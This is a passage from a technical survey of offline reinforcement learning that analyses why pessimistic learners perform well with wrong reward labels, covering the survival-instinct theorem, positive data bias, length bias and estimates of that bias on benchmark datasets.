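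A route may collect reward before it leaves the data, so assuming the worst that the labels allow is not always enough to keep a policy within the data. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where a similar problem can arise. The data never contain the action "right", and a pessimistic learner values it at $-1/(1-\gamma)$, as if it earned −1 forever. The learner prefers the recorded action, "left", because "left" has high rewards. If someone relabelled "left" with −1 at every step, the learner would value both actions equally.

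The usual theory avoids the issue by assuming rewards between 0 and 1 and comparing policies only on those rewards, which makes zero a natural floor for values. A survival instinct requires a lower floor than ordinary offline learning does. The update of Chi and colleagues, for example, never lets a value fall below zero. With zero rewards, it would value every action at zero, recorded or not, and nothing would keep the learner within the data.

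### Staying within the data as a constraint

Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a constrained problem, even though its algorithm contains no explicit constraint:

$$\max_\pi V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) \le 0.$$

Here $\tilde r$ is the reward in the data, right or wrong, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The cost $c_\mu(s,a)$ is 1 if $\mu(s,a) = 0$ and 0 otherwise, so $V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0)$ is the expected discounted number of steps that policy $\pi$ spends outside the data support. This number cannot be negative, so the constraint requires the policy never to leave the support. The analysis extends to any cost that is zero inside the support and positive outside it.

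Li and colleagues assume that the data cover the policy that is optimal for the true reward, so at least one policy satisfies the constraint. The learner's choice among the policies inside the data depends on $\tilde r$, not on this assumption.

The standard way to handle a constraint is to put a price $\lambda \ge 0$ on violating it. The resulting objective, called the Lagrangian, is

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda) = V^\pi_{\tilde r}(d_0) - \lambda V^\pi_{c_\mu}(d_0) = V^\pi_{\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu}(d_0).$$

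The second equality holds because the value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their values. Maximizing value with a penalty of $\lambda$ for each step outside the data is therefore the same as maximizing a different reward, $\tilde r - \lambda c_\mu$. This reward equals the label on every recorded pair and is $\lambda$ lower than $\tilde r$ everywhere else, so it is as consistent with the data as $\tilde r$ is. An algorithm that guards against every reward consistent with the data also guards against this one.

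### Admissibility

To make this precise, let $\mathcal R_R(\tilde r)$ be the set of reward functions $\bar r$ that equal $\tilde r$ on the data support and lie anywhere between $-R$ and 1 outside it. Li and colleagues call an algorithm $R$-admissible if, with high probability, its learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$\max_{\bar r \in \mathcal R_R(\tilde r)} \left[ V^{\pi}_{\bar r}(d_0) - V^{\hat\pi}_{\bar r}(d_0) \right] \le \mathcal E(\pi,\mu)$$

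for every policy $\pi$, where the error $\mathcal E(\pi,\mu)$ shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided that the data cover $\pi$. A single learned policy must do nearly as well as any covered policy under all these rewards at once, including the reward that charges $R$ for every step outside the data. The number $R$ measures how pessimistic the algorithm is.

The reason that pessimism gives this property resembles the earlier argument about a single choice among actions. Suppose that the algorithm computes a low estimate $\hat V(\pi)$ that lies below $V^\pi_{\bar r}$ for every $\bar r$ in the set. A covered policy never meets the places where these rewards differ. Its value is therefore the same under all of them, and with enough data the estimate comes close to it. Since the algorithm picks the policy with the highest estimate,

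$$V^{\hat\pi}_{\bar r} \ge \hat V(\hat\pi) \ge \hat V(\pi) \approx V^{\pi}_{\bar r}.$$

The guarantee covers all of the infinitely many rewards in the set without the extra data this would normally require. Statistical error arises only on recorded pairs, where all the rewards agree, and outside the support the proofs use a single bound based on the range of possible values.

### The proof of the survival instinct

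Let $\pi^\dagger$ be the best policy, judged by $\tilde r$, among those that never leave the data. Let $\kappa(\delta)$ be the most additional labelled return that a policy can gain over $\pi^\dagger$ by spending up to $\delta$ discounted steps outside, and let $K$ be an upper bound on $\kappa$. Li and colleagues assume that $\kappa(\delta)$ goes to zero with $\delta$ and that the data cover $\pi^\dagger$. Their Proposition 2 states that the policy of a $(K/\delta + 2)$-admissible algorithm then satisfies, with high probability,

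$$V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r} - V^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde r} \le \varepsilon_n \qquad\text{and}\qquad V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu} \le \delta + \kappa(\delta) + \varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ vanishes as the dataset grows. The proof finds a price high enough to discourage leaving the data, then uses admissibility to show that the learner behaves as if it had to pay that price.

We can bound the penalty for leaving the data by relaxing the constraint so that a policy may spend up to $\delta$ discounted steps outside. Let $\pi_\delta$ be the best policy under this relaxed constraint and $\lambda$ the corresponding Lagrange multiplier. The policy $\pi_\delta$ then maximizes the penalized return, which is a policy's value under $\tilde r$ minus $\lambda$ times the difference between its discounted steps outside and $\delta$. Its own penalized return is $V^{\pi_\delta}_{\tilde r}$, because either it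 spends exactly $\delta$ steps outside or $\lambda = 0$. The policy $\pi^\dagger$ spends no steps outside, so its penalized return is $V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r} + \lambda\delta$. Therefore $\lambda\delta \le V^{\pi_\delta}_{\tilde r} - V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r} = \kappa(\delta)$, and hence $\lambda \le K/\delta$.

**Applying admissibility.** Now define the reward $r^\dagger = \tilde r - (\lambda + 1)c_\mu$. It equals the labels on the data. Outside, it is never below $-1 - (K/\delta + 1) = -(K/\delta + 2)$, so it belongs to the set of rewards against which the algorithm protects itself. Since the data cover $\pi^\dagger$, admissibility gives

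$$V^{\pi^\dagger}_{r^\dagger} - V^{\hat\pi}_{r^\dagger} \le \varepsilon_n.$$

**Bounding the loss of return.** Under $r^\dagger$, the policy $\pi^\dagger$ incurs no penalty for leaving the data, while $\hat\pi$ may incur one. Removing the penalty therefore doesn't change the value of $\pi^\dagger$ and cannot lower the value of $\hat\pi$. So the gap between their values is no larger under $\tilde r$ than under $r^\dagger$, which gives the first inequality.

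**Bounding the time outside.** Written out, the admissibility inequality says that

$$V^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde r} - (\lambda + 1)V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu} \ge V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r} - \varepsilon_n.$$

But the choice of $\lambda$ ensures that no policy gets more than $V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r} + \kappa(\delta)$ after paying $\lambda$ per step outside:

$$V^{\hat\pi}_{\tilde r} - \lambda V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu} \le V^{\pi^\dagger}_{\tilde r} + \kappa(\delta).$$

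Subtracting the first line from the second leaves $V^{\hat\pi}_{c_\mu} \le \kappa(\delta) + \varepsilon_n$, which is slightly tighter than the stated bound. This bound comes from the extra 1 in the penalty. A penalty of $\lambda$ already cancels nearly everything the learner could gain outside the data, and the extra 1 makes each further step there a loss.

### What the error terms mean

The term $\varepsilon_n$ reflects limited data. The tolerance $\delta$ is a number in the analysis, not a setting of the algorithm. A smaller $\delta$ requires more pessimism because $R$ must be at least $K/\delta + 2$. The term $\kappa(\delta)$ measures how much labelled reward the agent can gain from a short excursion outside the data. With zero rewards there is nothing to gain, so $K = 0$ and $R = 2$ is enough. With negated rewards, leaving the data may let the agent escape a long series of losses, so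 $K$ can be large.

Discounting limits what the guarantee covers. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that leaves the data at once and never returns spends 100 discounted steps outside it. If the agent leaves after 500 steps, the total is only 0.66. A policy can therefore come close to satisfying the bound and still leave the data late in a long episode.

For problems with a fixed number of steps $H$ and no discounting, Li and colleagues argue that a penalty of $2H + 1$ for each step outside the data always suffices, which makes $\kappa(\delta)$ at most $(2H+1)\delta$. Two policies can differ by at most $2H$ in labelled return, and they claim that any policy that leaves the data takes at least one step outside it on average. The second claim is true when both the policy and the environment are deterministic, as in the grid world. If a recorded action leads outside the data only once in 100 tries,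 the expected number of steps outside may be as low as 0.01, and the penalty may have to be 100 times larger. The instinct still exists in such problems, but it requires much more pessimism than their formula suggests.

### Which algorithms qualify

Li and colleagues list nine algorithms as admissible when their settings make them pessimistic enough.

| Algorithms | How they treat what the data lack |
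|---|---|
| ATAC, PSPI | Evaluate a policy with the worst Q-function that fits the data |
| VI-LCB | Subtract a penalty that grows as the count falls, as PEVI does |
| PPI, PQI | Filter out actions whose estimated probability in the data is below a threshold |
| ARMOR, CPPO | Evaluate a policy in the worst model of the environment that fits the data |
| MOPO | Subtract a penalty inside a learned model of the environment |
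| MOReL | Send the agent to a permanently bad state when it leaves the known part of a learned model |

IQL and CQL are not on the list. They may still have a survival instinct, but Li and colleagues do not prove it. They remark that PPI and PQI are close in spirit to IQL, which has no explicit filter.

Several of the proofs cover altered versions of the published algorithms. The original theory assumed non-negative rewards, so Li and colleagues let the Q-functions of ATAC and PSPI take negative values and start VI-LCB from a negative floor. For MOPO, they describe how a proof would go but omit it. The claim looks doubtful for PPI and PQI. In the version Li and colleagues give, the filter multiplies the value of a rare action by zero. Zero is a low value when rewards are non-negative, but with negated rewards, recorded actions can have values below zero, and the filtered actions would then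 look better. The claim seems to require replacing the zero with a lower value.

### Whether the premises hold in practice

The algorithms in the experiments may not have been pessimistic enough for the theorem to apply. In ATAC and PSPI, Li and colleagues set the lowest training target at $-2/(1-\gamma)$ for rewards between −1 and 1, which corresponds to $R = 2$. This matches the requirement for zero rewards. The requirement is higher for other labels, and in the worst case $K$ can reach $2/(1-\gamma)$, or 200 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Even a loose tolerance of $\delta = 1$ would then require $R = 202$ and a floor of −20,200 instead of −200. The hopper's $K$ may be far below this worst case, but nobody has computed it. For random and negated rewards, the theorem explains why a survival instinct can arise but doesn't establish that these runs had to show one.

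More pessimism also requires more data. In the bound for ATAC, the error grows in proportion to the size of the floor and shrinks with the cube root of the number of transitions, so keeping the same error after doubling the floor requires eight times as much data. The factor is four for VI-LCB and 16 for MOReL. Li and colleagues say they did not try to make these bounds tight.

In the grid world, pessimism can fail when the dataset contains too few successful episodes. If it contained one instead of 100, each step of the route to the key would carry a penalty of 1. With zero rewards and $\beta = 1$, that route would be worth −20 and the lava route would still be worth −18.15, so PEVI would choose the lava. A good way of surviving must therefore occur often enough in the data to keep its penalty small.

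The theory also assumes that the algorithm finds the policy it is searching for. Jin and colleagues split the loss of any offline algorithm into three parts: misleading estimates on poorly covered trajectories, missing information about the optimal policy, and imperfect optimization. In a small table, PEVI avoids the optimization error by comparing every action, but a method that uses a neural network isn't guaranteed to avoid it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis ignores the difficulty of finding a survival policy, and the poor results on tasks such as drawer-open suggest that this difficulty is real.

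### What counts as inside the data

All the admissibility proofs assume finite numbers of states and actions, where a state-action pair either has positive probability or doesn't. Robots have continuous joint angles and torques, for which a definition based on positive probability is both too strict and too loose.

The definition is too strict when applied to the recorded sample, because a new action will almost never exactly equal a recorded one. The network has to treat nearby actions as known, and how near they must be depends on how it generalizes. When applied to the distribution behind the sample, the definition is too loose. In Meta-World, Li and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the controller's actions, which gives every action a positive density. Read literally, the constraint then rules out hardly any action in the states that the controller visits. The survival instinct observed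 there must come from the sample being sparse in some regions, which the indicator cost $c_\mu$ does not measure.

Jiang and Xie write that extending a guarantee from finite to continuous state spaces is mostly a formality if the guarantee does not depend on the number of states. The bounds of Li and colleagues depend on the numbers of states and actions, so extending them to robots would need a new proof with some assumption about smoothness. Until then, "inside the data" in the robot experiments roughly means similar enough to the recordings that the network does not assign a very low value. This similarity is hard to check independently of the result.

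### Why choosing recorded actions is not enough

The grid world also shows that choosing only recorded actions is not enough to keep a learner within the data. Every action on the way to the lava was recorded, and these actions are four times as common in the data as those on the good route. Li and colleagues note that behaviour cloning needs a stronger condition to stay within the data, such as every recording being a complete trajectory without interventions or time limits.

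The proof for ATAC has a similar limitation. It assumes that $\mu$ is the distribution of states and actions that some mixture of policies visits when run from the start. Truncated recordings do not have this form because they lack the policy's later behaviour, yet survival differs most from copying single actions on these recordings. The proof for PSPI does not need this assumption, so it fits the edited hopper data better.

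A learner that plans ahead avoids the lava because its value updates carry the floor value back from the end of the recording. Discounting weakens its effect on earlier steps. In the earlier Meta-World example with random rewards and $\gamma = 0.998$, the 500-step failure had a discounted return of about 158, against 45 for the 100-step success. The floor is −1,000. Discounted over 500 steps, it lowers the failed attempt's value by about 368, to −210, well below the success. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the floor would be −200 and would lower the failed attempt's value by only 1.3. The failed attempt would then be worth 48 and the success 32, so the learner would prefer the failed attempt.

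The same calculation assumes that the learner recognizes that the state at the time limit is outside the data. PEVI can do this because it keeps separate values for each step. The robot-arm algorithms are given only the current state, and an arm hovering near its object after 500 steps may look much like one hovering there after 50. If the network treats the two as the same, the arm can hover indefinitely without leaving the data.

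## When staying within the data is enough: positive data bias

A pessimistic learner still has to choose among the policies that stay within its data, and a wrong reward may lead it to the worst of them. In the grid world, the wrong reward did no harm because only the route to the key ran for all 20 steps. This is an example of what Li and colleagues call positive data bias, where policies that stay within the data and do well on the wrong reward also do well on the true one.

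### The definition

For a labelled reward $\tilde r$, let $\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ be the set of near-solutions to the constrained problem of the previous section. These are the policies whose labelled return is at most $\delta$ below that of the best in-support policy and that spend at most $\delta$ discounted steps outside the data. Let $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ be a set of rewards that the labels might follow. The data distribution $\mu$ is $\frac{1}{\epsilon}$-positively biased with respect to this set if, for every $\delta \ge 0$,

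$$\max_{\tilde r \in \tilde{\mathcal R}} \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\delta)} \left[ V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0) - V_r^{\pi}(d_0) \right] \le \epsilon + O(\delta).$$

Here $r$ is the true reward and $\pi^*$ is its optimal policy. The first maximum is over the rewards in the set, and the second is over the policies that a successful learner might return for each reward, so $\epsilon$ is the largest loss any of these policies has on the true task. A smaller $\epsilon$ means a stronger bias, and the bias is infinite if $\epsilon = 0$.

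A dataset has positive bias only with respect to a particular set of rewards. If the set contains just the true reward, any data that cover the optimal policy have infinite bias, because the best in-support policy (one that never leaves the data) is then the optimal one. If the set contains the zero reward, all in-support policies tie, and $\epsilon$ is determined by the worst of them. The negated reward gives the same $\epsilon$, since the in-support policy that maximizes it has the lowest true return. In both cases $\epsilon$ is the gap in true return between the optimal policy and the worst in-support policy, and no other wrong reward can make it larger.

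By this definition, zero rewards are as dangerous as negated ones. In the experiments they usually did less damage, because all policies score the same under zero rewards, so training doesn't push the algorithm toward the worst one.

### The main theorem

The survival instinct and positive bias combine in one step. Under the conditions of the previous section, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi^\dagger_{\tilde r}(\iota)$ with high probability, where $\iota = \delta + \kappa(\delta) + \varepsilon_n$. The definition then gives

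$$V_r^{\hat\pi}(d_0) \ge V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0) - \epsilon - O(\iota).$$

This is the half of Li and colleagues' main result that concerns performance. They state the result informally as Theorem 1 and formally as Theorem 2. More pessimism and more data make $\iota$ smaller but don't change $\epsilon$, which depends only on the task, the data support and the set of rewards.

The other half concerns safety:

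$$(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr\left(\hat\pi \text{ has left the data by step } t\right) \le \iota.$$

If $T$ is the step at which the policy first leaves the data, the left side is the expected value of $\gamma^T$, so this bound, like the earlier one on time spent outside, mainly restricts early departures. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, the corresponding bound applies to the probability of ever leaving. Neither bound contains $\epsilon$, so a policy can satisfy the safety guarantee even when the data has no positive bias, as the hopper that stood still for 1,000 steps did. The guarantee concerns physical safety only if the recorded states are safe.

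Li and colleagues call offline RL "doubly robust" because it can find a near-optimal policy if either the rewards are correct or the data have a positive bias. They borrow the name from offline policy evaluation, where a doubly robust estimator is accurate if either of its two models is right. Both cases follow from the same theorem, applied to a set containing only the true reward in the first case and to a larger set of rewards in the second. Both require sufficient pessimism and data that cover the optimal policy. If the data cover only weaker policies, $\epsilon$ also includes the gap between the optimal policy and the best of those, even when the reward labels are correct.

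### Rewards that rank the recorded policies alike

A wrong reward is harmless if it puts the in-support policies in the same order as the true reward does. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analysed in 1999. It assigns a number $h(s)$, the potential, to each state and uses the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[h(s')] - h(s).$$

A designer might set a robot arm's potential $h$ to minus its distance from the goal, so that moving closer earns extra reward. Over a whole trajectory, each $\gamma h(s')$ cancels the discounted $-h(s')$ from the next step, leaving only $-h(s_0)$. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

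Li and colleagues allow for errors in the reward. If $\tilde r$ differs from a shaped reward by at most $\epsilon_1$ on recorded pairs, the value of an in-support policy changes by at most $\epsilon_1/(1-\gamma)$, and the difference in value between two such policies changes by at most twice that. The data are then $\frac{1-\gamma}{2\epsilon_1}$-positively biased. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01 per step, the loss is at most 2 out of a possible 100. The error can be much larger outside the data, as long as it is finite, because it matters only in proportion to the time a policy spends there. An online learner lacks this protection because it may explore the places where the reward is badly wrong.

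### Data from an optimal policy

If an optimal policy produced the data, every reward between −1 and 1 is harmless. For the proof, let $\ell(s,a) = V_r^*(s) - Q_r^*(s,a)$ be the loss from taking action $a$ once and acting optimally afterwards. By an identity called the performance difference lemma, a policy's total loss is the discounted sum of these single losses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[\ell(s_t,a_t)] = V_r^{\pi^*}(d_0) - V_r^{\pi}(d_0).$$

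An optimal policy takes only actions for which $\ell$ is zero, so a policy that copies actions recorded from one has losses only on steps outside the data. This explains why nearly every algorithm scored well on the walker2d and halfcheetah expert data regardless of the reward.

If the expert is good but not optimal, Li and colleagues also require it to be deterministic. A deterministic expert takes only one action in each state, so the learner can stay within the data only by copying it. The learner's loss is then no larger than the expert's, up to the usual error terms.

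An expert who occasionally takes bad actions shows why the condition matters. Suppose a task has one state and two actions, one earning 1 and the other 0, and the expert takes the bad action 1% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal return is 100, the expert's is 99, and behaviour cloning gets about the same as the expert. But a policy that always takes the bad action also stays within the data, and it earns 0. If the reward labels are negated, this becomes the best in-support policy. So $\epsilon = 100$, the worst possible value, even though the data come from a nearly perfect expert.

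The support records only whether an action occurs at all, so a real algorithm that also uses how often it occurs may do better here than the definition suggests. In 10,000 recorded steps, the good action occurs about 9,900 times and the bad one 100 times. A count penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ is then about 0.01 for the good action and 0.1 for the bad one. This difference is enough to make the learner choose well with zero rewards, but not with negated rewards, where the bad action's label is a full point higher.

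### Length bias

Most recorded behaviour is not expert behaviour, but the data can still have a positive bias if bad episodes ended early. Li and colleagues call this length bias, meaning that longer recorded trajectories are closer to optimal. A policy that stays within the data for a long time must then behave like the long trajectories.

Common ways of collecting data can produce a positive data bias. Li and colleagues point out that people often stop and reset a robot that is clearly making no progress, because their time is limited. They also give two rules that would guarantee the bias. One keeps only steps whose reward is within $\epsilon'$ of the highest possible. The other keeps only near-optimal actions, meaning those with $V_r^*(s) - Q_r^*(s,a) \le \epsilon'$. By the performance difference lemma, the return of a policy that stays within the data's support is then at most $\epsilon'/(1-\gamma)$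 below optimal.

Li and colleagues write that these conditions hold in the grid world and in the hopper and walker2d data other than medium-replay. Strictly, they do not hold in the grid world, because its data include the step onto the lava, which earns −1 and returns about one point less than the best alternative. A weaker condition in their appendix fits better. It allows bad actions in the data if they make it hard to avoid leaving the data later. If every action that loses more than $\beta$ adds at least $\alpha$ to the expected discounted time outside the data, a policy that spends at most $\delta$ steps outside loses at most $(\beta + \delta/\alpha)/(1-\gamma)$. Stepping onto the lava meets this condition because the data contain no action after it. A lurch that makes the hopper certain to fall meets it for the same reason, provided the fall itself is missing from the data.

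The hopper and walker2d have length bias because their episodes end with a fall and their true reward includes points for each upright step. We can estimate how much of the wrong-reward performance this accounts for by imagining a policy that earns the same average reward per step as the behaviour policy but never falls. Its score would be the behaviour policy's score multiplied by 1,000, the maximum episode length, and divided by the behaviour policy's average episode length.

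| Dataset | Average length | Behaviour score | Same pace for 1,000 steps | ATAC, range over wrong rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 457 | 44.3 | 97 | 91.5–94.0 |
| walker2d-medium | 840 | 62.0 | 74 | 72.7–76.8 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 197 | 15.0 | 76 | 48.1–77.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 276 | 14.8 | 54 | 42.3–67.2 |

On the two medium datasets, the prediction is within six points of every score. A single policy produced each dataset, and the learned policies seem to do roughly what that policy did without falling over. On the medium-replay datasets, the scores span 25 points or more. These datasets record many ways to stay upright, and the reward determines which one the learned policy uses.

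Halfcheetah episodes all last 1,000 steps, however badly the robot runs, so their length doesn't indicate their quality. In halfcheetah-medium-expert, complete episodes have scores from 0 to nearly 100, so staying within these data rules out very little. The halfcheetah expert data do have a positive bias, but it comes from the near-optimal policy that produced them.

For tasks with a fixed number of steps $H$, Li and colleagues give a condition that one could check on a plot of episode length against return. If every recorded episode that lasts all $H$ steps comes within $H\epsilon'$ of the optimal return, they conclude that the data are $\frac{1}{H\epsilon'}$-positively biased. When several policies produced the data, the argument appears to overlook that a learner can combine steps from different episodes. For example, suppose that in a two-step task one policy earns 0 and then 1, another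 earns 1 and then 0, and both pass through the same state in between. The optimal return is 2 and both recorded episodes earn 1, so the condition implies a loss of at most 1. But a learner can stay within the data and still earn 0 by taking the first policy's first step and the second policy's second step. A strong correlation between length and return is therefore good evidence of length bias only if the long episodes resemble one another.

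### A safe loop in the grid world

The grid world example worked because every recorded behaviour that survived also reached the key. Suppose we add 100 episodes in which the agent turns in place for all 20 steps. The table gives the values PEVI would compute with $\beta = 1$, using the floor from the previous section and again treating the routes as separate from the first step.

| Rewards | Route to the key | Loop, recorded for 20 steps | Loop, cut after 19 steps |
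|---|---|---|---|
| True | −1.08 | −2.20 | −5.09 |
| Zero | −2.00 | −2.00 | −3.90 |
| Random (on average) | 8.00 | 8.00 | 5.60 |
| Negated | −2.92 | −1.80 | −4.71 |

With true rewards, PEVI still goes to the key. With zero rewards the two routes tie, and one more recording of the loop would make PEVI choose the loop. With random rewards the choice depends on chance, and with negated rewards the agent turns in circles. The $\epsilon$ in the definition rises from 0 to 1.12, the difference between a return of 0.92 and one of −0.20. The agent is as safe as before, but pessimism no longer leads it to the key.

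In the last column, the recorder stops every unsuccessful episode one step early, which is enough to restore the bias. The loop then reaches the floor at step 20 and loses under all four rewards. Li and colleagues built this rule into their grid world, ending any episode that had not reached the key within 19 steps. They explain that in a task with a fixed number of steps, the goal must be the only place where the agent can stay until the end, and they suggest either ending failures one step early or extending successes by one step.

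Whoever applies such a rule has to know which episodes succeeded, so the episode lengths contain information about the task even if every reward label is zero. This helps explain how a learner can succeed with wrong rewards, since it still gets a signal about the goal from episode length, which most people do not think of as a reward.

### Poor data can help and good data can mislead

Positive bias depends little on the average quality of the recorded behaviour. In the original grid world, four in five episodes end in lava and the mean return is −0.63, yet the bias is infinite. The expert who errs 1% of the time has an almost perfect average but no useful bias. Li and colleagues stress this difference from imitation learning, which normally assumes expert data.

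The bias can also favor bad behavior. Suppose that recording in the grid world stops as soon as the agent reaches the key, without marking this as a final state, but continues for 20 steps when the agent loops. The route to the key then has nine recorded steps followed by the floor, which is −23 at step 10 under the true rewards. PEVI values this route at −22.98 and the loop at −2.20, so it chooses the loop even though every reward label is correct.

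Li and colleagues warn that in such cases offline RL would not lead to the right behaviour even with the right reward. This doesn't contradict double robustness, because the guarantee for correct rewards depends on coverage, and the new data no longer cover the optimal policy to the end of the episode. They also expect that relabelling the rewards would not easily correct gender or racial bias in the data. If a lender's records contain no loans to some group, for instance, a pessimistic learner will avoid making such loans whatever rewards someone assigns to the existing records.

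### Estimating the bias

Computing $\epsilon$ exactly would require knowing the environment and searching all in-support policies. Li and colleagues propose to estimate the bias from training runs instead. Let $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ be the true returns of an algorithm trained on the three wrong rewards, and $\hat J^*$ an estimate of the optimal return. Then

$$\text{estimated positive bias} = \frac{\hat J^*}{\max\{\hat J^* - \min\{J_{\text{zero}}, J_{\text{rand}}, J_{\text{neg}}\},\, 0\}}.$$

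On a normalized scale where 100 is optimal, ATAC's lowest score on hopper-medium is 91.5, so the estimate is 100/(100 − 91.5), or about 11.8. Its lowest score on halfcheetah-medium-expert is 41.0, which gives 100/(100 − 41), or about 1.7. The estimate is 1 for a learner that scores zero and infinite for one that scores 100.

The scale exaggerates differences near the top. A score of 90 gives an estimate of 10, 95 gives 20 and 99 gives 100, so an ordinary difference between random seeds can double the estimate. The lowest of the three scores contains the same information and is easier to read.

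The following estimates, calculated in the same way, show how strongly the result depends on the algorithm.

| Dataset | ATAC | PSPI | IQL | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 11.8 | 8.6 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| hopper-expert | ∞ | ∞ | 1.9 | 1.0 | ∞ |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
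| halfcheetah-random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

On the hopper-expert dataset, the estimated positive data bias is infinite for ATAC but about 1 for CQL, even though both use the same data. A value of 1 means the dataset has no useful bias. CQL scores 0.7 with zero rewards, but it also scores 0.6 with correct rewards once terminal transitions are removed, so its low estimate reflects the algorithm's instability. The formula therefore measures the dataset and the algorithm together, which Li and colleagues partly acknowledge by labelling their main chart as the bias "given by ATAC".

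The estimate can also be too high. The definition uses the worst policy that nearly solves the constrained problem, but a training run produces only one policy, which may happen to be better than the worst. Li and colleagues also chose each algorithm's settings by its true score, which pushes the estimate up. A high estimate therefore shows that some tuned algorithm can do well on these data without the right reward, but not that every sufficiently pessimistic algorithm would.

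A low value is also ambiguous. On halfcheetah-random, ATAC scores 2.2 whatever the reward, while CQL scores 30.7 with the true reward and at most 1.0 with a wrong one. The reward affects only CQL's score, yet both estimates are close to 1 because the definition compares everything with the optimal policy. To tell whether the reward matters on a given dataset, one also has to look at the true-reward score.

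### Measuring the bias without training agents

Li and colleagues leave quantifying positive bias without running offline RL to future work. Since then, researchers who needed to know whether learning from a dataset depends on its reward have mostly still trained agents to find out. Choi and colleagues trained agents with the same three wrong rewards on each of their datasets and treated high performance with any of them as a reason not to use the dataset. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on their work in choosing medium-replay data, because random or constant rewards are not enough to learn from it. The zero-reward scores in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* also come from training runs.

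Some older measures can be computed from the recorded data alone. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) defines trajectory quality as the normalized average return and state-action coverage as the normalized number of distinct state-action pairs. It finds that behaviour cloning competes with the best offline algorithms when trajectory quality is high. *Measuring Data Quality for Dataset Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) looks for datasets that have a low average return but a few very good trajectories, or that contain a lot of exploration.

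Neither trajectory quality nor coverage measures positive bias. Trajectory quality is low in the original grid world data and high in the data from the expert who errs 1% of the time, yet the grid world data have more positive bias. Coverage is more relevant, since broad data usually leave more ways to survive, but a count of distinct state-action pairs does not show whether those ways are good or bad. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* (2020) includes the distribution of episode lengths in its list of dataset characteristics. This distribution could reveal length bias if one also knew each episode's return.

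*Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) applies the two measures from 2021 to job scheduling, where the learner assigns operations to machines to finish all jobs as early as possible. All recorded trajectories have the same length, and the reward at each step matches the final objective exactly. The paper reports that its algorithm's performance depends more on coverage than on trajectory quality, and that the algorithm can learn from random solutions. This fits the theory of Li and colleagues, in which a learner with a correct reward and no length bias gains from having more to choose from. The paper did not test wrong rewards, so it doesn't show how much they would hurt performance.

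No one appears to have published a way to measure positive bias without training by the end of 2026, and the definition suggests why this is difficult. For zero or negated rewards, $\epsilon$ depends on the worst policy that stays within the data, and finding that policy is itself an offline RL problem. Dynamic programming solves it exactly for small tabular problems. For a robot, a simpler substitute would be the lowest true return among the recorded episodes that run to full length. It would correctly show weak positive bias in halfcheetah-medium-expert, where some complete episodes score close to 0. But it requires the true returns, misses trajectories spliced together from different episodes, and doesn't measure whether a particular algorithm is pessimistic enough to benefit from the bias.

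## How the effect differs from imitation, survival bonuses and random-reward gains in language models

An agent can do well with a wrong reward for reasons other than pessimism. A learner that copies its data ignores the reward too. An online learner may survive only because its reward happens to be positive, and some language models get better at mathematics when trained with random rewards.

### Imitation

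Offline RL looks most like imitation when all rewards are zero. Li and colleagues compare this case to offline imitation learning with the behaviour policy as the expert. Offline imitation theory guarantees only a policy about as good as the expert, but on hopper-medium, ATAC with zero rewards scored more than twice as high as the behaviour policy.

A pessimistic learner can outscore behaviour cloning by avoiding rare actions that end an episode. Suppose a robot lurches once in every 500 recorded steps on average, every lurch leads to a fall, and the recording stops just before the fall. Behaviour cloning reproduces the lurch at the same rate. The cloned policy's chance of lasting 1,000 steps is $0.998^{1000}$, or about 14%, and its average episode lasts about 430 steps. A pessimistic learner with zero rewards gives the lurch a low value because no recorded action follows it. It therefore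 avoids lurching and can last all 1,000 steps, although it acts just like the cloned policy in 499 steps out of 500. The hopper-medium results are much like this, with similar scores per step and much longer episodes.

If no recording stops early, the learner has no such mistakes to avoid. This is true of halfcheetah, where ATAC with wrong rewards does no better than copying.

With zero rewards, IQL should reduce to behaviour cloning. Its value estimates all settle at zero, so no recorded action looks better than another, and the last step of the algorithm imitates them all with equal weight. On Meta-World, as expected, IQL with zero rewards scores within four points of behaviour cloning on both peg insertion and drawer-open. The match is looser on halfcheetah-medium-expert, where IQL scores about 11 points below behaviour cloning. Imitation therefore probably explains most of IQL's zero-reward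 results, but it does not explain ATAC's result on peg insertion, where ATAC with zero rewards beats behaviour cloning by 30 points.

Before anyone studied wrong rewards systematically, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) compared offline RL with behaviour cloning in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* They found that offline RL can do significantly better when rewards are sparse or the data are noisy. On long tasks, offline RL trained on sufficiently noisy data could beat behaviour cloning trained on expert data. They tested this on robotic manipulation, maze navigation and Atari games.

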